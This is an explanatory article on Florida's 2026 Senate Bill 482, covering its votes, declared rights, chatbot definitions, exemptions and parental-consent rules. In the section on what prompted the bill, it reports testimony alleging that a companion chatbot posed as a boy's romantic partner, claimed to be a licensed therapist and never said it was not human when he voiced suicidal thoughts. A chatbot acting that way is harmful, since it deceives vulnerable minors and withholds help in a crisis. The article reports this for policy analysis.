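# Florida's 2026 AI Bill of Rights (Senate Bill 482)

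## The bill and the January 2026 committee vote

On 21 January 2026 the Florida Senate's Committee on Commerce and Tourism voted 10–0 for Senate Bill 482 (SB 482), the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights". Senator Tom Leek, the Republican who chaired the committee, had filed the bill on 22 December 2025, and Governor Ron DeSantis had made the subject a priority. SB 482 would have set rules for chatbots, children's accounts with them, the personal data that AI companies hold and the commercial use of AI-made likenesses. The full Senate passed the bill in March and a refiled version in April, but the House of Representatives took up neither, and the bill did not become law. The first bill's official history, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026), ends on 13 March with "Died in Messages", meaning that the House had received the bill but not acted on it.

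In January the committee voted on the bill as Leek had filed it (the January text). On 18 February the Senate's Appropriations Committee approved a rewritten version (the February text), and the full Senate amended that version before passing it.

Much of the bill concerned companion chatbots, which are programs that hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language and imitate human character and feeling. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) noted that this design may lead users, especially children and teenagers, to trust the chatbot and form a relationship with it. A bank's help-desk bot may run on similar technology, but it is not designed for users to confide in. The bill would have regulated companion chatbots more strictly than other bots, but only for users under 18.

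### How a Florida bill becomes law

A bill can start in either chamber of the legislature. The Florida Senate's *How an Idea Becomes a Law* explains that a legislator sponsors the bill and it goes to one or more committees that deal with its subject, each of which can amend, pass or reject it. If the committees pass the bill, it goes to the floor for a vote by the whole chamber, then to the other chamber, which repeats these steps. If the second chamber changes the text, the bill can go back and forth until the two agree. The state constitution, quoted in FindLaw's *Passage of bills*, requires a majority vote in each house to pass a bill.

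The governor has no formal role until then. The governor may sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. According to 50 Constitutions' *Executive approval and veto*, the constitution allows seven days for a veto, or fifteen if the legislature ends its session or begins a recess of more than thirty days within those seven.

WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Tampa, reported that fewer than half of all bills proposed in Florida reach a chamber's calendar. Ed Benton, a political scientist, told the station that a committee may ignore a bill it dislikes or run out of time, and that in both cases the bill fails for lack of action.

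SB 482 had to clear two Senate committees, first Commerce and Tourism and then Appropriations. Representative Alex Rizo had filed an identical bill, HB 1395, in the House so that both chambers could work on the same text at once. In January, Commerce and Tourism approved SB 482 by ten votes to none. The bill's sponsor chaired the committee and was already promising to change the text. The vote is good evidence that senators of both parties supported the bill's aim, but weaker evidence that they had agreed on how to achieve it.

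### What prompted the bill

DeSantis announced the proposal on 4 December 2025 at a press conference in The Villages, a retirement community in central Florida. He warned of "an age of darkness and deceit" if government did not deal with AI properly, according to WLRN's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025). Megan Garcia, an Orlando lawyer, stood beside him. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024 after a long involvement with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to customised characters. His chatbot was modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The Alligator, a student newspaper in Gainesville, reported that his death became part of the push for AI regulation among Florida lawmakers.

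Garcia had given her fullest public account in September 2025, when she testified under oath to a United States Senate subcommittee. In the transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), she described chatbots that engaged her son in sexual role play, posed as romantic partners and claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. She testified that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who was. The platform had no way to alert an adult.

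No court has tested this account at trial or decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its founders and Google in October 2024, and the defendants agreed to settle two weeks before the Florida hearing. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the federal court in Florida then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement. Fortune (2026), which covered this and similar settlements with other families, found no admission of liability in the court filings. A legislature may act on less than a court would need, but anyone who cites the case in support of a bill should describe it as an allegation that ended in a settlement.

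The case does explain the content of the bill's rules for minors. The January text addressed most of the failings that Garcia described. It would have required platforms to remind a minor every hour that the chatbot was not human, take reasonable measures against material harmful to minors, and notify a consenting parent if the child expressed a wish to self-harm. MultiState's *Inside Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"*, an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, likewise presents the parental-consent rule as a response to the death.

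The January text of Leek's bill left out several of DeSantis's December proposals, which were listed in the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025). It did not ban offering "licensed" therapy or mental health counselling through AI, or otherwise address chatbots that pose as licensed therapists. It also omitted the governor's limits on insurers' use of AI, which would have barred them from denying a claim on an AI system's decision alone. The proposals on data centres went into a separate bill, SB 484. Leek's bill narrowed other proposals. DeSantis had wanted parents to see a child's conversations with any large language model, the kind of system behind general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, but the January text gave them that access only for companion chatbots.

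Later in December, Governor DeSantis held a roundtable with both of the boy's parents. President Trump had by then signed an order against state AI laws, but Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025) reports that DeSantis was not worried the order would stop his proposal.

### The hearing of 21 January

Leek argued to the committee that if neither Florida nor Congress acted, "those protections won't exist for Florida's children and vulnerable adults", according to CBS News' *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" amid tech group's opposition*. This is a reasonable argument for acting, but it fits the children better than the adults, because the January text had no provisions specifically for vulnerable adults. An adult in distress would have received the same hourly notice as any other companion chatbot user, and no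 other safeguard against what the chatbot might produce.

Senator Carlos Guillermo Smith, a Democrat from Orlando, called parts of the bill a move in the right direction but asked for clearer definitions of artificial intelligence and of chatbots. He also wanted the law to state plainly that nobody may use AI to abuse a child sexually or emotionally. Leek replied that he expected parts of the bill to be "tightened". Route Fifty's *‘I think about Jurassic Park’*, a report first published by the Florida Phoenix, quotes him promising "tighter definitions" the next time senators saw the text. The February text replaced the definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "companion chatbot", which fulfilled that promise at least in form.

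Critics urged Leek to expand the bill to deal with data breaches and protect workers who feared that AI would take their jobs. He declined, saying that this was a consumer protection bill and "not the universe of things that could be done". The choice was probably sound, because a narrow bill is easier to explain and gives fewer interests a reason to oppose it. The title is an odd fit, however, because readers will expect an AI "bill of rights" to cover work.

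The bill's supporters formed an unusual coalition, ranging from the Florida AFL-CIO, the state's federation of labour unions, to the Christian Family Coalition, a conservative religious group. Rich Templin of the AFL-CIO told senators that AI made him think of *Jurassic Park* and its warning that being able to do something is no reason to do it. Ryan Kennedy of the Florida Citizens Alliance, which also supported the bill, said that one-third of children were choosing AI companions for "serious interactions". His figure resembles one from Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, but that figure covers only teenagers, not all children. Keesing and Sunderland (2025), two policy specialists at the advocacy group Issue One, cite the organisation's findings that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once and that roughly one in three relied on them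 for social interaction or relationships.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed the bill. Its directors include people from Google, Amazon and Apple, according to its *Board of Directors & Executives* page. In a letter to the Senate dated 9 January, *SB 482* (2026), CCIA argued that the bill was too broad and vague, threatened innovation and free expression, and would add to a patchwork of conflicting state laws.

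### What the bill contained

The January text ran to 23 pages and would have taken effect on 1 July 2026. Its parts were these:

- **Declared rights:** a list of nine rights relating to AI.
- **Minors and companion chatbots:** no account for anyone under 18 without a parent's consent, with controls for the parent and safeguards for the child.
- **Notices from bots:** a pop-up message at the start of a conversation and every hour after that, telling the user that no human is on the other end.
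- **Personal data:** no sale or disclosure of users' personal information by AI companies unless it was deidentified, meaning that nobody could reasonably link it to a person or to that person's device.
- **Public contracts:** no government purchases of AI from companies tied to a "foreign country of concern", such as China or Russia.
- **Likenesses:** no commercial use of a person's AI-generated image or likeness without consent.
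- **Enforcement:** investigations and lawsuits by the Department of Legal Affairs, which is the state attorney general's department, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation of the rules on minors, bots and data.

### The declared rights

The list of rights gave the bill its name and much of its publicity, but it would have changed the law less than the bill's other parts. The table compares each of the nine rights in the January text, the Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), with the rule a person could have relied on.

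| Declared right | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| To use AI, within the law, to improve one's own life and other people's | None; the right puts no duty on anyone |
| To supervise and limit one's minor children's use of AI | The bill's own section on minors, for companion chatbots only |
| To know whether one is dealing with a human or an AI | The bill's own section on bots |
| To know whether AI companies collect one's personal or biometric data, and to expect them to protect and deidentify it | The bill's own limits on selling data; a 2023 privacy law that covers certain very large companies |
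| To sue people who use AI to exploit one's likeness commercially | An existing law on likenesses, which the bill would have amended |
| To have the law's protection against crimes such as fraud and stalking, with or without AI | Existing criminal law |
| To have the same protection against crimes that involve turning existing images into sexual ones | Existing criminal law |
| To know whether AI had any part in making a political advertisement | A 2024 election law of narrower scope |
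| To sue people who use AI to defame one | Existing defamation law |

Two sentences after the list limit its legal effect. Floridians could exercise these rights "in accordance with existing law", and the section "may not be construed as creating new or independent rights or entitlements". The list would therefore have left protections under statutes and court-made rules in place without adding any. Most of the entries restate existing Florida law. Those on children and on knowing that one is talking to a machine depend on binding duties later in the bill, and would have had very little effect without them.

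The clause matters most where a declared right is wider than the law behind it, and political advertising is the clearest case. The declared right covers any advertisement made "in whole or in part" with AI. According to the Florida Senate staff analysis, the 2024 law requires a disclaimer only if the AI-generated content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened, and only if its maker meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. A campaign that used AI to write its script or add a sunset behind its candidate doesn't need a disclaimer under that law, and wouldn't have needed one under SB 482. CBS News nevertheless listed the right to know about AI in political advertisements among the bill's contents without mentioning the limiting clause, so many readers must have taken it for a new rule.

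The bill had a similar gap on data collection. It would have restricted what AI companies could do with personal information, but no section required them to tell users they were collecting it. Floridians who wanted to know would have had to rely on the Florida Digital Bill of Rights of 2023, which lets consumers ask a company to confirm that it is processing their data. That law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also meet a further test, such as earning half their revenue from online advertising or running a very large app store. It would not cover a start-up with a popular companion chatbot, so that start-up's users would have had no way to enforce the "right to know" that the bill declared.

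The February text, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), expanded the list to twelve rights. One new right was to prevent a companion chatbot from engaging with a user as a copyrighted character without the copyright owner's written consent. Another applied the same idea to living people, and the last extended the protection of copyrighted characters to generative AI in general. The additions recall the Setzer case, in which the chatbot played a character from a television series. However, the only change to the limiting clause was from "Floridians" to "Residents", and the February text's official title, which lists the bill's provisions, mentions no duty concerning copyrighted characters. A copyright owner who objected to a chatbot's use of a character would still have had only the claims that existing copyright law provided.

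There is a respectable reason for the limiting clause. The rights are broad and the January text defined artificial intelligence even more broadly, so a free-standing right to control a child's use of AI might have let parents sue the maker of almost any modern software, from search engines to spelling checkers. The clause prevents such suits. Courts and officials might also have used the list to infer the legislature's purpose when a later section was unclear, though it is hard to say how much weight a statement of purpose carries when the next sentence withholds any new entitlement. The drawback is that citizens may believe they hold rights they cannot enforce. A legislature that wanted voters to know about every use of AI in a political advertisement would have to rewrite the election law itself and specify who must give notice and what happens if they do not.

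## Deciding which chatbots and companies are covered

The rights declared in SB 482 would not have given anyone a new legal claim, so the bill's effect would have come from its binding duties. Each duty applied only to products or companies that met a definition. The table gives the four main definitions from the Florida Senate's February text and the duty that depended on each.

| Term | What it covered | Duty that depended on it |
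|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives | None directly, but the term formed part of the two AI definitions below and of the limits on public contracts |
| Bot | An online application whose actions or posts come wholly or almost wholly from software | Notice to users, at the start and every hour, that no human is on the other end |
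| Companion chatbot | A chatbot that can meet a user's social needs in certain ways | Parental consent, parental controls and safeguards for users under 18 |
| Artificial intelligence technology company | A business or organisation that makes AI, collects data for it or "implements" it | No sale or disclosure of users' personal information unless deidentified |

None of the four terms had a size threshold. Unlike Florida's 2023 privacy law, SB 482 would have applied even to a one-person business with a chatbot on its website.

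Leek had promised tighter definitions, but his new definition of artificial intelligence was looser in at least one respect. The January text had required a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs, a requirement that helps distinguish software trained on data from software that follows hand-written rules. The February text dropped this requirement. A spreadsheet that flags overdue invoices arguably met the new definition, because it makes a recommendation for a human-defined objective. The January text had also included systems with implicit objectives, which the February text did not mention, but this narrowing would have excluded few commercial products.

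A bot did not need to use AI, so a help menu with four buttons and a scripted reply would have counted. The definition referred to the posts "of the account", which fits a fake profile on a social network better than a help window on a shop's website. A court would probably have applied it to help windows anyway, because the notice concerned dialogue between a user and a machine.

The widest term was "artificial intelligence technology company", because its definition included the verb "implements", and a dentist who books appointments with AI software implements AI. The bill also defined a "user" as anyone living in Florida who accesses a website, app or online service, whether or not it involves AI. Read literally, the two definitions would have stopped a furniture shop that forecasts its stock with AI from giving an online customer's name and address to a delivery firm. That result was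 probably unintended, and a drafter could avoid it by limiting the restriction to information that people give to an AI product.

### The test for a companion chatbot

Under the bill, a child needed a parent's consent to have an account with a companion chatbot, so the definition of that term determined which products the rule covered. Both the January and February texts defined a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's "social needs", a phrase neither text defined. The two texts differed on how the chatbot had to meet those needs.

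Under the Florida Senate's January text, the ways included showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The wording is identical to that of California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, as the California Assembly summarises it. The February text replaced it with three features:

- The chatbot remembers earlier interactions and the user's preferences, so as to personalise the conversation and encourage the user to continue.
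- It asks emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct response.
- It sustains an ongoing dialogue personalised to the user.

Two wording changes in the February text made this test much narrower. The January text introduced its features with "including by", which suggests examples, whereas the February text used only "by", which suggests a complete list. The February text also joined the three features with "and", so the natural reading is that a chatbot needed all three to meet the test. A company whose chatbot lacked one would have had no duty under these rules to seek a parent's consent, offer parental controls or take measures against harmful material.

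The unprompted questions would have been the easiest feature to remove. A company could have told its chatbot never to raise the user's feelings first, and kept the memory, the affectionate manner and the romantic role play. The February test included none of the conduct that Megan Garcia had described to the United States Senate. Her son's death helped to inspire the rules, but a chatbot that posed as a child's romantic partner might have escaped them if it waited for the child to bring up emotions.

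The attorney general's department could have replied that a chatbot able to ask about feelings qualified even if it seldom did, because the definition depended on what a chatbot is "capable of". That argument is good against a company whose chatbot asks about feelings once a week, but much weaker against one that has trained its chatbot not to ask.

The February test was clearer, however, because a company can check whether its chatbot has a memory and asks about feelings, but would struggle to show that a fluent chatbot has no human-like features. To get that clarity, Leek narrowed the bill's coverage and gave up the match with California, which would have let companies sort their products once for both states.

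Another part of the bill contained a better model. Its definition of a school AI tool excluded any product "designed, marketed, or configured" to meet a student's social needs, simulate friendship or an emotional relationship, or use relationship-building or human-like design to keep the student engaged. Any one of these purposes was enough to exclude a product. If a legislature defined companion chatbots by the same list, a company could not avoid coverage by removing a single feature. The definition would probably also cover some general assistants because of their warm manner, and legislators would have to decide whether they wanted that.

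### The exemptions

Both texts excluded certain products from the definition of a companion chatbot. The January text had three exemptions. The February text kept them with some changes, extended the one for video games to theme parks and added one for school tools. The resulting list was:

- **Business uses:** chatbots used only for customer service, for a business's internal operations, productivity and analysis, or for purposes such as internal research and technical assistance.
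- **Video games and theme parks:** chatbots that keep to the game or park and do not discuss mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors.
- **Smart speakers:** stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce responses likely to stir emotion.
- **School tools:** AI tools that a school provides for teaching and that have no companionship purpose. These had separate rules on notice to parents and their right to opt out.

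An exemption removed only the duties for companion chatbots. A shop's service bot still counted as a bot under the bill, so its operator would have had to give the hourly notice. The February text lifted that duty only for bots used solely by employees for a business's internal operations.

Adding the word "internal" improved the exemption for business uses. The January text had exempted chatbots used only for "a business's operational purposes", so a company that sells companionship could have claimed that providing it was an operational purpose. The word "only" still caused some uncertainty, because it made the exemption depend on how people used the chatbot. A lonely customer who confides in a bank's help-desk bot is no longer using it only for customer service, even if that is all the bank intended it for.

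The theme-park exemption applied only to large parks. The Florida Senate's staff analysis of the refiled bill, SB 2-D, cites an existing statute that requires a theme park to have at least 25 contiguous acres owned and controlled by one business, and at least a million visitors a year. A small zoo with the same chatbot could not have used this exemption. The size requirements are hard to justify as child protection, because the risk to a child depends on the conversation, not the size of the park. The conditions on what the chatbot may discuss were the useful part of the exemption, and they would have worked as well without the size requirements.

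However, those conditions also had a fault, because they could penalize a game for referring a child to help. If a child tells a video-game character that she wants to hurt herself and the character replies with the number of a crisis line, it has arguably discussed self-harm, and the game could lose its exemption. The game would keep its exemption if the character changed the subject instead. A drafter should state that referring a user to help does not count as discussing the topic.

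The definition of a video game was also dated. It described a game on an "electronic amusement device" with its own monitor, or one designed for use with a television or computer monitor. This fits arcade machines and consoles well, but phones, which many children play on, are less clearly amusement devices.

Neither later version changed the companion test or its exemptions. The Florida Senate's March text repeated the February definitions word for word. Elsewhere in the bill, it added provisions that let AI companies sell or disclose information where federal law specifically authorised it, and barred schools from giving pupils AI tools before grade 6 except under staff supervision or to support English learners and pupils with disabilities. The staff analysis of SB 2-D lists the same companion test and exemptions. The Florida Senate's official bill history, *SB 2-D* (2026), records a 37–1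 vote on 28 April and shows that the House received the "Original Filed Version", so senators passed those definitions without amendment.

### Six products under both tests

The effect of the February rewrite is easier to see with examples. The table applies both tests to six imaginary products.

| Product | January text | February text |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant that remembers its users | Probably covered | Probably not covered, unless it asks about feelings unprompted |
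| Companion app with a persona, a memory and daily questions about mood | Covered | Covered, while it keeps all three features |
| Shop's service bot for orders and returns | Exempt | Exempt |
| Smart speaker that plays music and sets timers | Exempt | Exempt |
| Character in a console game | Exempt, while it keeps to the game | Exempt, while it keeps to the game |
| Maths tutor that a school provides | Possibly covered, if it has a persona and remembers pupils | Exempt, if it has no companionship purpose |

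The rewrite changed the likely result for the general assistant and the school tutor. The tutor's exemption depended on who supplied it, so the same program downloaded by a family at home would not have been exempt. Its maker would have needed to show that it did not meet the main test for coverage. A program that only taught fractions would clearly not meet that test, but one that began each lesson by asking how the child was feeling might.

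The change for general assistants was the more important one. A teenager can confide in a general assistant as readily as in a companion app, and the assistant may remember what the teenager said last month. The January text had already narrowed DeSantis's plan for parental access to companion chatbots, but its definition was loose enough to include many general assistants. The February text probably excluded most of them. A legislature may have good reasons for that choice, since the same assistant also helps with homework and a parental consent rule would restrict both uses. But it should make the choice openly, and a list of features does not make the choice obvious.

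Exempt products could also lose their exemptions as they improved. Neither text would have exempted a speaker that runs a modern language model and remembers the family's troubles, because it sustains a relationship across interactions. The speaker would probably have been a companion chatbot under the January text, but under the February text only if it also asked emotional questions unprompted.

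### The charge that the definitions were too broad

In its letter of 9 January, the trade group CCIA (2026) called all four definitions "broad and imprecise". It argued that they would cover customer-service chat, workplace software, educational platforms, accessibility technologies and automated moderation or safety tools, and that the bill treated them all the same. It predicted that companies unsure of their duties would limit features or withdraw services, leaving consumers with fewer choices.

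CCIA's letter overstated its case even as a criticism of the January text, which already exempted customer-service and business chatbots from the companion rules. The bill also treated tools differently, requiring a bot's operator to give a notice and a companion platform to obtain a parent's consent. But CCIA was right that each of its examples could fall under at least one of the four terms.

The February text made the bill less vague but only partly narrowed it. The three features made "companion chatbot," which had been the vaguest term, much clearer. Exemptions for school tools and employee-only bots gave schools and employers the relief that CCIA's examples called for. Customer-service chat still needed the hourly notice, which is burdensome, though the requirement is clear.

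The February text addressed little else on CCIA's list. It had no general exemption for accessibility tools, such as a program that describes pictures aloud to a blind user. A program that removes abusive posts might still have counted as a bot, because its actions are not those of a person, although it is hard to say when a user "interacts" with it. The wording of the definitions of "bot" and "artificial intelligence technology company" did not change. CCIA's objection to the company definition therefore remained strong, since the definition was so wide that it could have restricted data sharing by almost any modern business. The better complaint about the companion test after February was that it covered too little.

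### Exemptions in other states' bills

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 news report, examined chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but added limits on companies' duties or liability. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. According to Transformer, this exemption could free companies such as Google and Meta from the rules, which typically included reminders that the chatbot is not human and measures to prevent responses that prompt suicidal thoughts.

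Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and a company representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, described a familiar practice of lobbyists supplying whole bills and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about Google's role. The similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove that Google wrote the exemptions.

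Some of these states later passed chatbot laws. Eleven states had done so by June 2026, including Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). These laws may not include the exemptions in the March bills, since exemptions can change before a bill passes.

SB 482 had no general exemption for chatbots built into another service. A companion character inside a social network would have faced the same test as one with its own app. The closest exception was for games and theme parks, and it applied only if the chatbot kept to the game or park. Omitting a general exemption is also safer for similar laws, because a company can move a chatbot into a larger service without changing its conversations with children.

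The definition of an account holder can leave a similar gap. Arizona's extra rules for children applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", and critics told Transformer that companies could ignore children who used a free service without registering. SB 482 also used the term "account holder" but defined it to include anyone the platform recognised by a unique identifier, so a child who never signed up could have counted if the platform tracked the child's device.

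Florida's definition had a different weakness in that it covered only people the platform knew or had reason to believe were residents, meaning those who had lived in the state for more than six of the previous twelve months. A child who moved to Florida in June would have had to wait until December for the companion chatbot protections. The hourly notice from bots applied to any user living in the state, with no waiting period.

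## Obtaining a parent's consent and giving parents control

A company whose product counted as a companion chatbot would have had to refuse an account to anyone aged 17 or under unless a parent or guardian consented. The rule set no minimum age and treated all children the same, so a parent could have consented for a six-year-old. The January, February and March texts all contained this rule, with small differences in wording.

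None of the three specified how a parent should consent. A platform could have asked for a signature, a card payment or a tick in a box, which a child could provide without the parent. A stricter rival bill by Senator Colleen Burton, the Florida Senate's *SB 1344* (2026), required a platform to link the child's account to a parent's account, verify the parent's age and obtain "verifiable parental consent" through that account. SB 482 allowed the Department of Legal Affairs to adopt rules, so the department might have set a standard later, but it was not required to do so before companies had to redesign their sign-up pages. A drafter should name at least one acceptable method in the statute itself.

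The bill also had no rule for parents who disagree. One parent's consent was enough, and only the consenting parent gained powers over the account. If a divorced mother approved an account and the father objected, the bill would have given him no right to see the conversations or close the account.

### The five powers of a consenting parent

Under the Florida Senate's February text, the platform would have had to let a consenting parent do five things:

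- receive copies of all past and present conversations between the child and the chatbot;
- limit how long the child could use the chatbot each day;
- limit the days of the week and the hours when the child could use it;
- block contact between the child and other account holders on the platform;
- receive "timely notifications" if the child told the chatbot of a desire or intent to harm themselves or others.

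The time limits are easy to understand and build. A parent might allow half an hour a day and nothing after nine on school nights. The power to block contact deals with the risk from strangers rather than from the chatbot, since some platforms also let users talk to one another.

The alert requirement related most directly to a child's safety, but it was loosely worded. The bill did not define "timely", and an alert that arrives the next morning may be too late. A platform would also have had to decide which remarks express a desire or intent to do harm. If it alerted parents to every song lyric about death, they would soon ignore the alerts.

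A more serious gap is that the bill required nothing for the child at that moment. *SB 482 Technical Notes* (2026), a review of the January text by a task force of lawyers in the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, pointed out that California and New York both require companion chatbots to refer users at risk to crisis services. A Florida House bill, Representative Christine Hunschofsky's HB 659, would have required referrals to 988, the national crisis line. SB 482 relied on the parent alone, who might be asleep, at work or the cause of the distress. Chatbots do not reliably make such referrals on their own. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that only 39% of those who had discussed their feelings with AI had ever learned from a chatbot where to get mental health support. Legislatures should require both the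 alert and the referral.

The five powers did not include control over features that keep a child talking. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, gives the example of a companion that becomes "sad" when a user does not log in every day. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewards at unpredictable intervals, but ITIF would rather let parents adjust such features, because what harms one child may help another.

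The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues introduced in April 2026, takes a similar approach. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), parents could switch off rewards and notifications, block payments and limit the chatbot's memory. These settings would start at their most protective level. SB 482 set no such defaults, so a parent who consented and did nothing more would have left the child with unlimited time on the chatbot.

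### Closing an account and deleting its data

SB 482 provided for closure in three situations, each with its own deadline.

| Reason for closure | When it would have taken effect |
|---|---|
| The platform treats the account as a minor's and no parent has consented | After 90 days, unless the account holder successfully disputes it |
| The child asks | Within 5 business days |
| The consenting parent asks | Within 10 business days |

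After any of these closures, the platform would have had to permanently delete all the personal information it held relating to the account, unless state or federal law required the platform to keep it. The bill set no deadline for the deletion itself.

Oddly, a parent's request to close an account could have taken twice as long as a child's. A mother who had just read that a chatbot was encouraging her son to starve himself might have waited two weeks for the account to close. In the meantime, she could have limited his daily time, probably to zero, but only if she knew she had that power.

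The shorter deadline for children could make it harder for parents to get copies of conversations. A teenager who learned that a parent was about to ask for them could close the account first, and the platform would then have to delete the conversations. If the chatbot had harmed the child, the deletion might also destroy the family's evidence. A drafter could require the platform to keep the records for a short period after closure, though this would reduce the child's privacy somewhat.

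### How a platform would learn a user's age

A platform cannot ask for a parent's consent unless it knows that a user is under 18, and SB 482 required no age check. A company might learn a user's age from the birth date given at sign-up, a remark about school in a conversation, or a letter from a parent. It might also use software that estimates age from a person's habits, which companies often do to choose advertisements.

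The duty to close accounts applied to a minor's account only if the platform itself treated the account as a minor's "for purposes of targeting content or advertising". This test is fair, because a company should not sell advertisers access to teenagers while telling a regulator that it cannot tell which users are teenagers. It also spares users from handing over identity documents.

The duty to close minors' accounts was weak because it would have applied only when a company sorted users by age to target content or advertising. A subscription app that never sorted its users this way would have had no accounts to close, and an app that did could have avoided the duty by stopping. It is also unclear whether a company "targets content" when it applies stricter safety filters to suspected teenagers. If so, the duty would have applied to companies that tried to protect teenagers but not to those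 that didn't try. A drafter could avoid both problems by requiring closure whenever a company knows or has good reason to believe that a user is a minor, and by listing the company's own advertising categories as one form of proof.

The general ban on accounts without consent still applied to every companion platform. It made no exception for a company that did not know a user's age, but the state could have sought penalties only for a knowing or reckless violation. A company that received a birth date showing a child of 14 and opened the account anyway would have knowingly violated the ban. A company that asked for a birth date and believed a false answer probably would not have, although the department might have called the company reckless if the app was plainly popular with children. The February text also denied a company time to correct a violation if it had "willfully or knowingly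 disregarded" the user's age.

The bill let parents demand the closure of an account only if they had consented to it, so a parent who discovered a secret account had only an indirect remedy. The parent could have written to the company with the child's age, and keeping the account open after that would have been a knowing violation. The bill set no deadline for acting on such a letter.

### A 15-year-old with a false birth date

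Suppose SB 482 had taken effect in July 2026, and in August a 15-year-old joined a companion app using a false birth date that made her 19. The app's operator would have broken the consent rule from the first day, but would have faced no penalty unless it had acted knowingly or recklessly. Her parents would have received no consent request and no alerts. Because the app had her registered as an adult, she would also have gone without the measures against harmful material that the bill required for minors.

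On 1 September the app's advertising software places her in a group aged 13 to 17. The duty to close her account then applies, and the 90 days for a dispute run until 30 November. The bill did not require the app to suspend the account in the meantime, so she could have kept talking to the chatbot for three months after the company began to treat her as a child. The safeguards for minors would have applied during that time, but her parents would not have received alerts, because only a parent who had consented had a right to them.

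She might also have disputed the closure. The bill required her to do so "effectively" but did not specify what evidence would count, and a company with an interest in keeping her as a user might have accepted the same false birth date again. If she did nothing, the company would have closed the account and deleted her personal information. It would then have had little left to recognise her by if she returned the next day with another false date.

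If the app had carried no advertising and had not sorted its users by age, none of this would have happened, and she could have kept the account until she turned 18.

### Age checks as an alternative

The Florida Bar's task force reported that several commentators had noticed the missing age check. It suggested adding a "reasonable age verification measure", such as a government identity document or another commercially reasonable method, and took the wording from the GUARD Act, a federal bill. The February text did not include this measure.

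The task force's suggestion would have needed more work. It borrowed a definition from the GUARD Act, which aims to keep minors off companion chatbots, so the definition required a method that can "prevent access by minors". But SB 482 would have let minors use the chatbots with a parent's consent. The task force also tied the age check to parental consent, which would miss a 15-year-old who claims to be 19, because nobody would ask her parents. A working rule would have to check every new user's age before asking for any parent's consent.

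SB 1344 did that. The task force's comparison of three Florida bills shows how differently their sponsors approached the same problem.

| Bill | Age check | Role of parents | Response to self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 482 | None required | Consent and five powers | Alert to the parent |
| SB 1344 | All users, with existing accounts frozen until checked | Consent through a linked account | None |
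| HB 659 | Required | Not specified | Crisis-line referral under a published protocol |

SB 482 gave parents the most control, but it had the weakest provisions for identifying which users were children. SB 1344 would have led to more children being identified, but their parents could have done little beyond approving the account.

A drawback of checking everyone's age is that adults would also have to prove theirs before using a companion chatbot. Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox*, a news report on a federal bill about young people and AI, describes privacy advocates who oppose that bill because they fear it would create a massive database of user information. Florida senators heard a similar complaint about SB 482 in January. According to Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances AI "bill of rights"* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, the founder of a civic group called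 the bill a "de facto digital ID system". That description fits SB 1344 better, because SB 482 did not require anyone to prove their identity.

Congress was considering a simpler rule in the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from using companion chatbots. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, although members acknowledged that it would be hard to pass, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US Senate AI bill would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use*. A ban removes the question of what parents may see, but it needs a reliable age check even more than SB 482 did.

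### How many teenagers use AI companions

The best-known figures come from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. It is the source of the 72% and one-in-three figures that Issue One's specialists cited. Robb and Mann also found that 52% used an AI companion at least a few times a month. They defined AI companions broadly, including general assistants such as ChatGPT when used as companions as well as Character.AI and Replika, and chatting about one's day was enough to count.

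The same report is probably the source of the claim at the January hearing that one-third of children were choosing AI companions for "serious interactions". Robb and Mann asked the 758 teenagers who had used a companion whether they had ever chosen it over a real person to discuss something important or serious, and 33% said yes. That is about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed. Around half of those who said yes had done so only once or twice, and just 4% of users did so frequently. It would have been accurate to say that about a quarter of teenagers had ever done this, which would still have been a good reason to hold a hearing.

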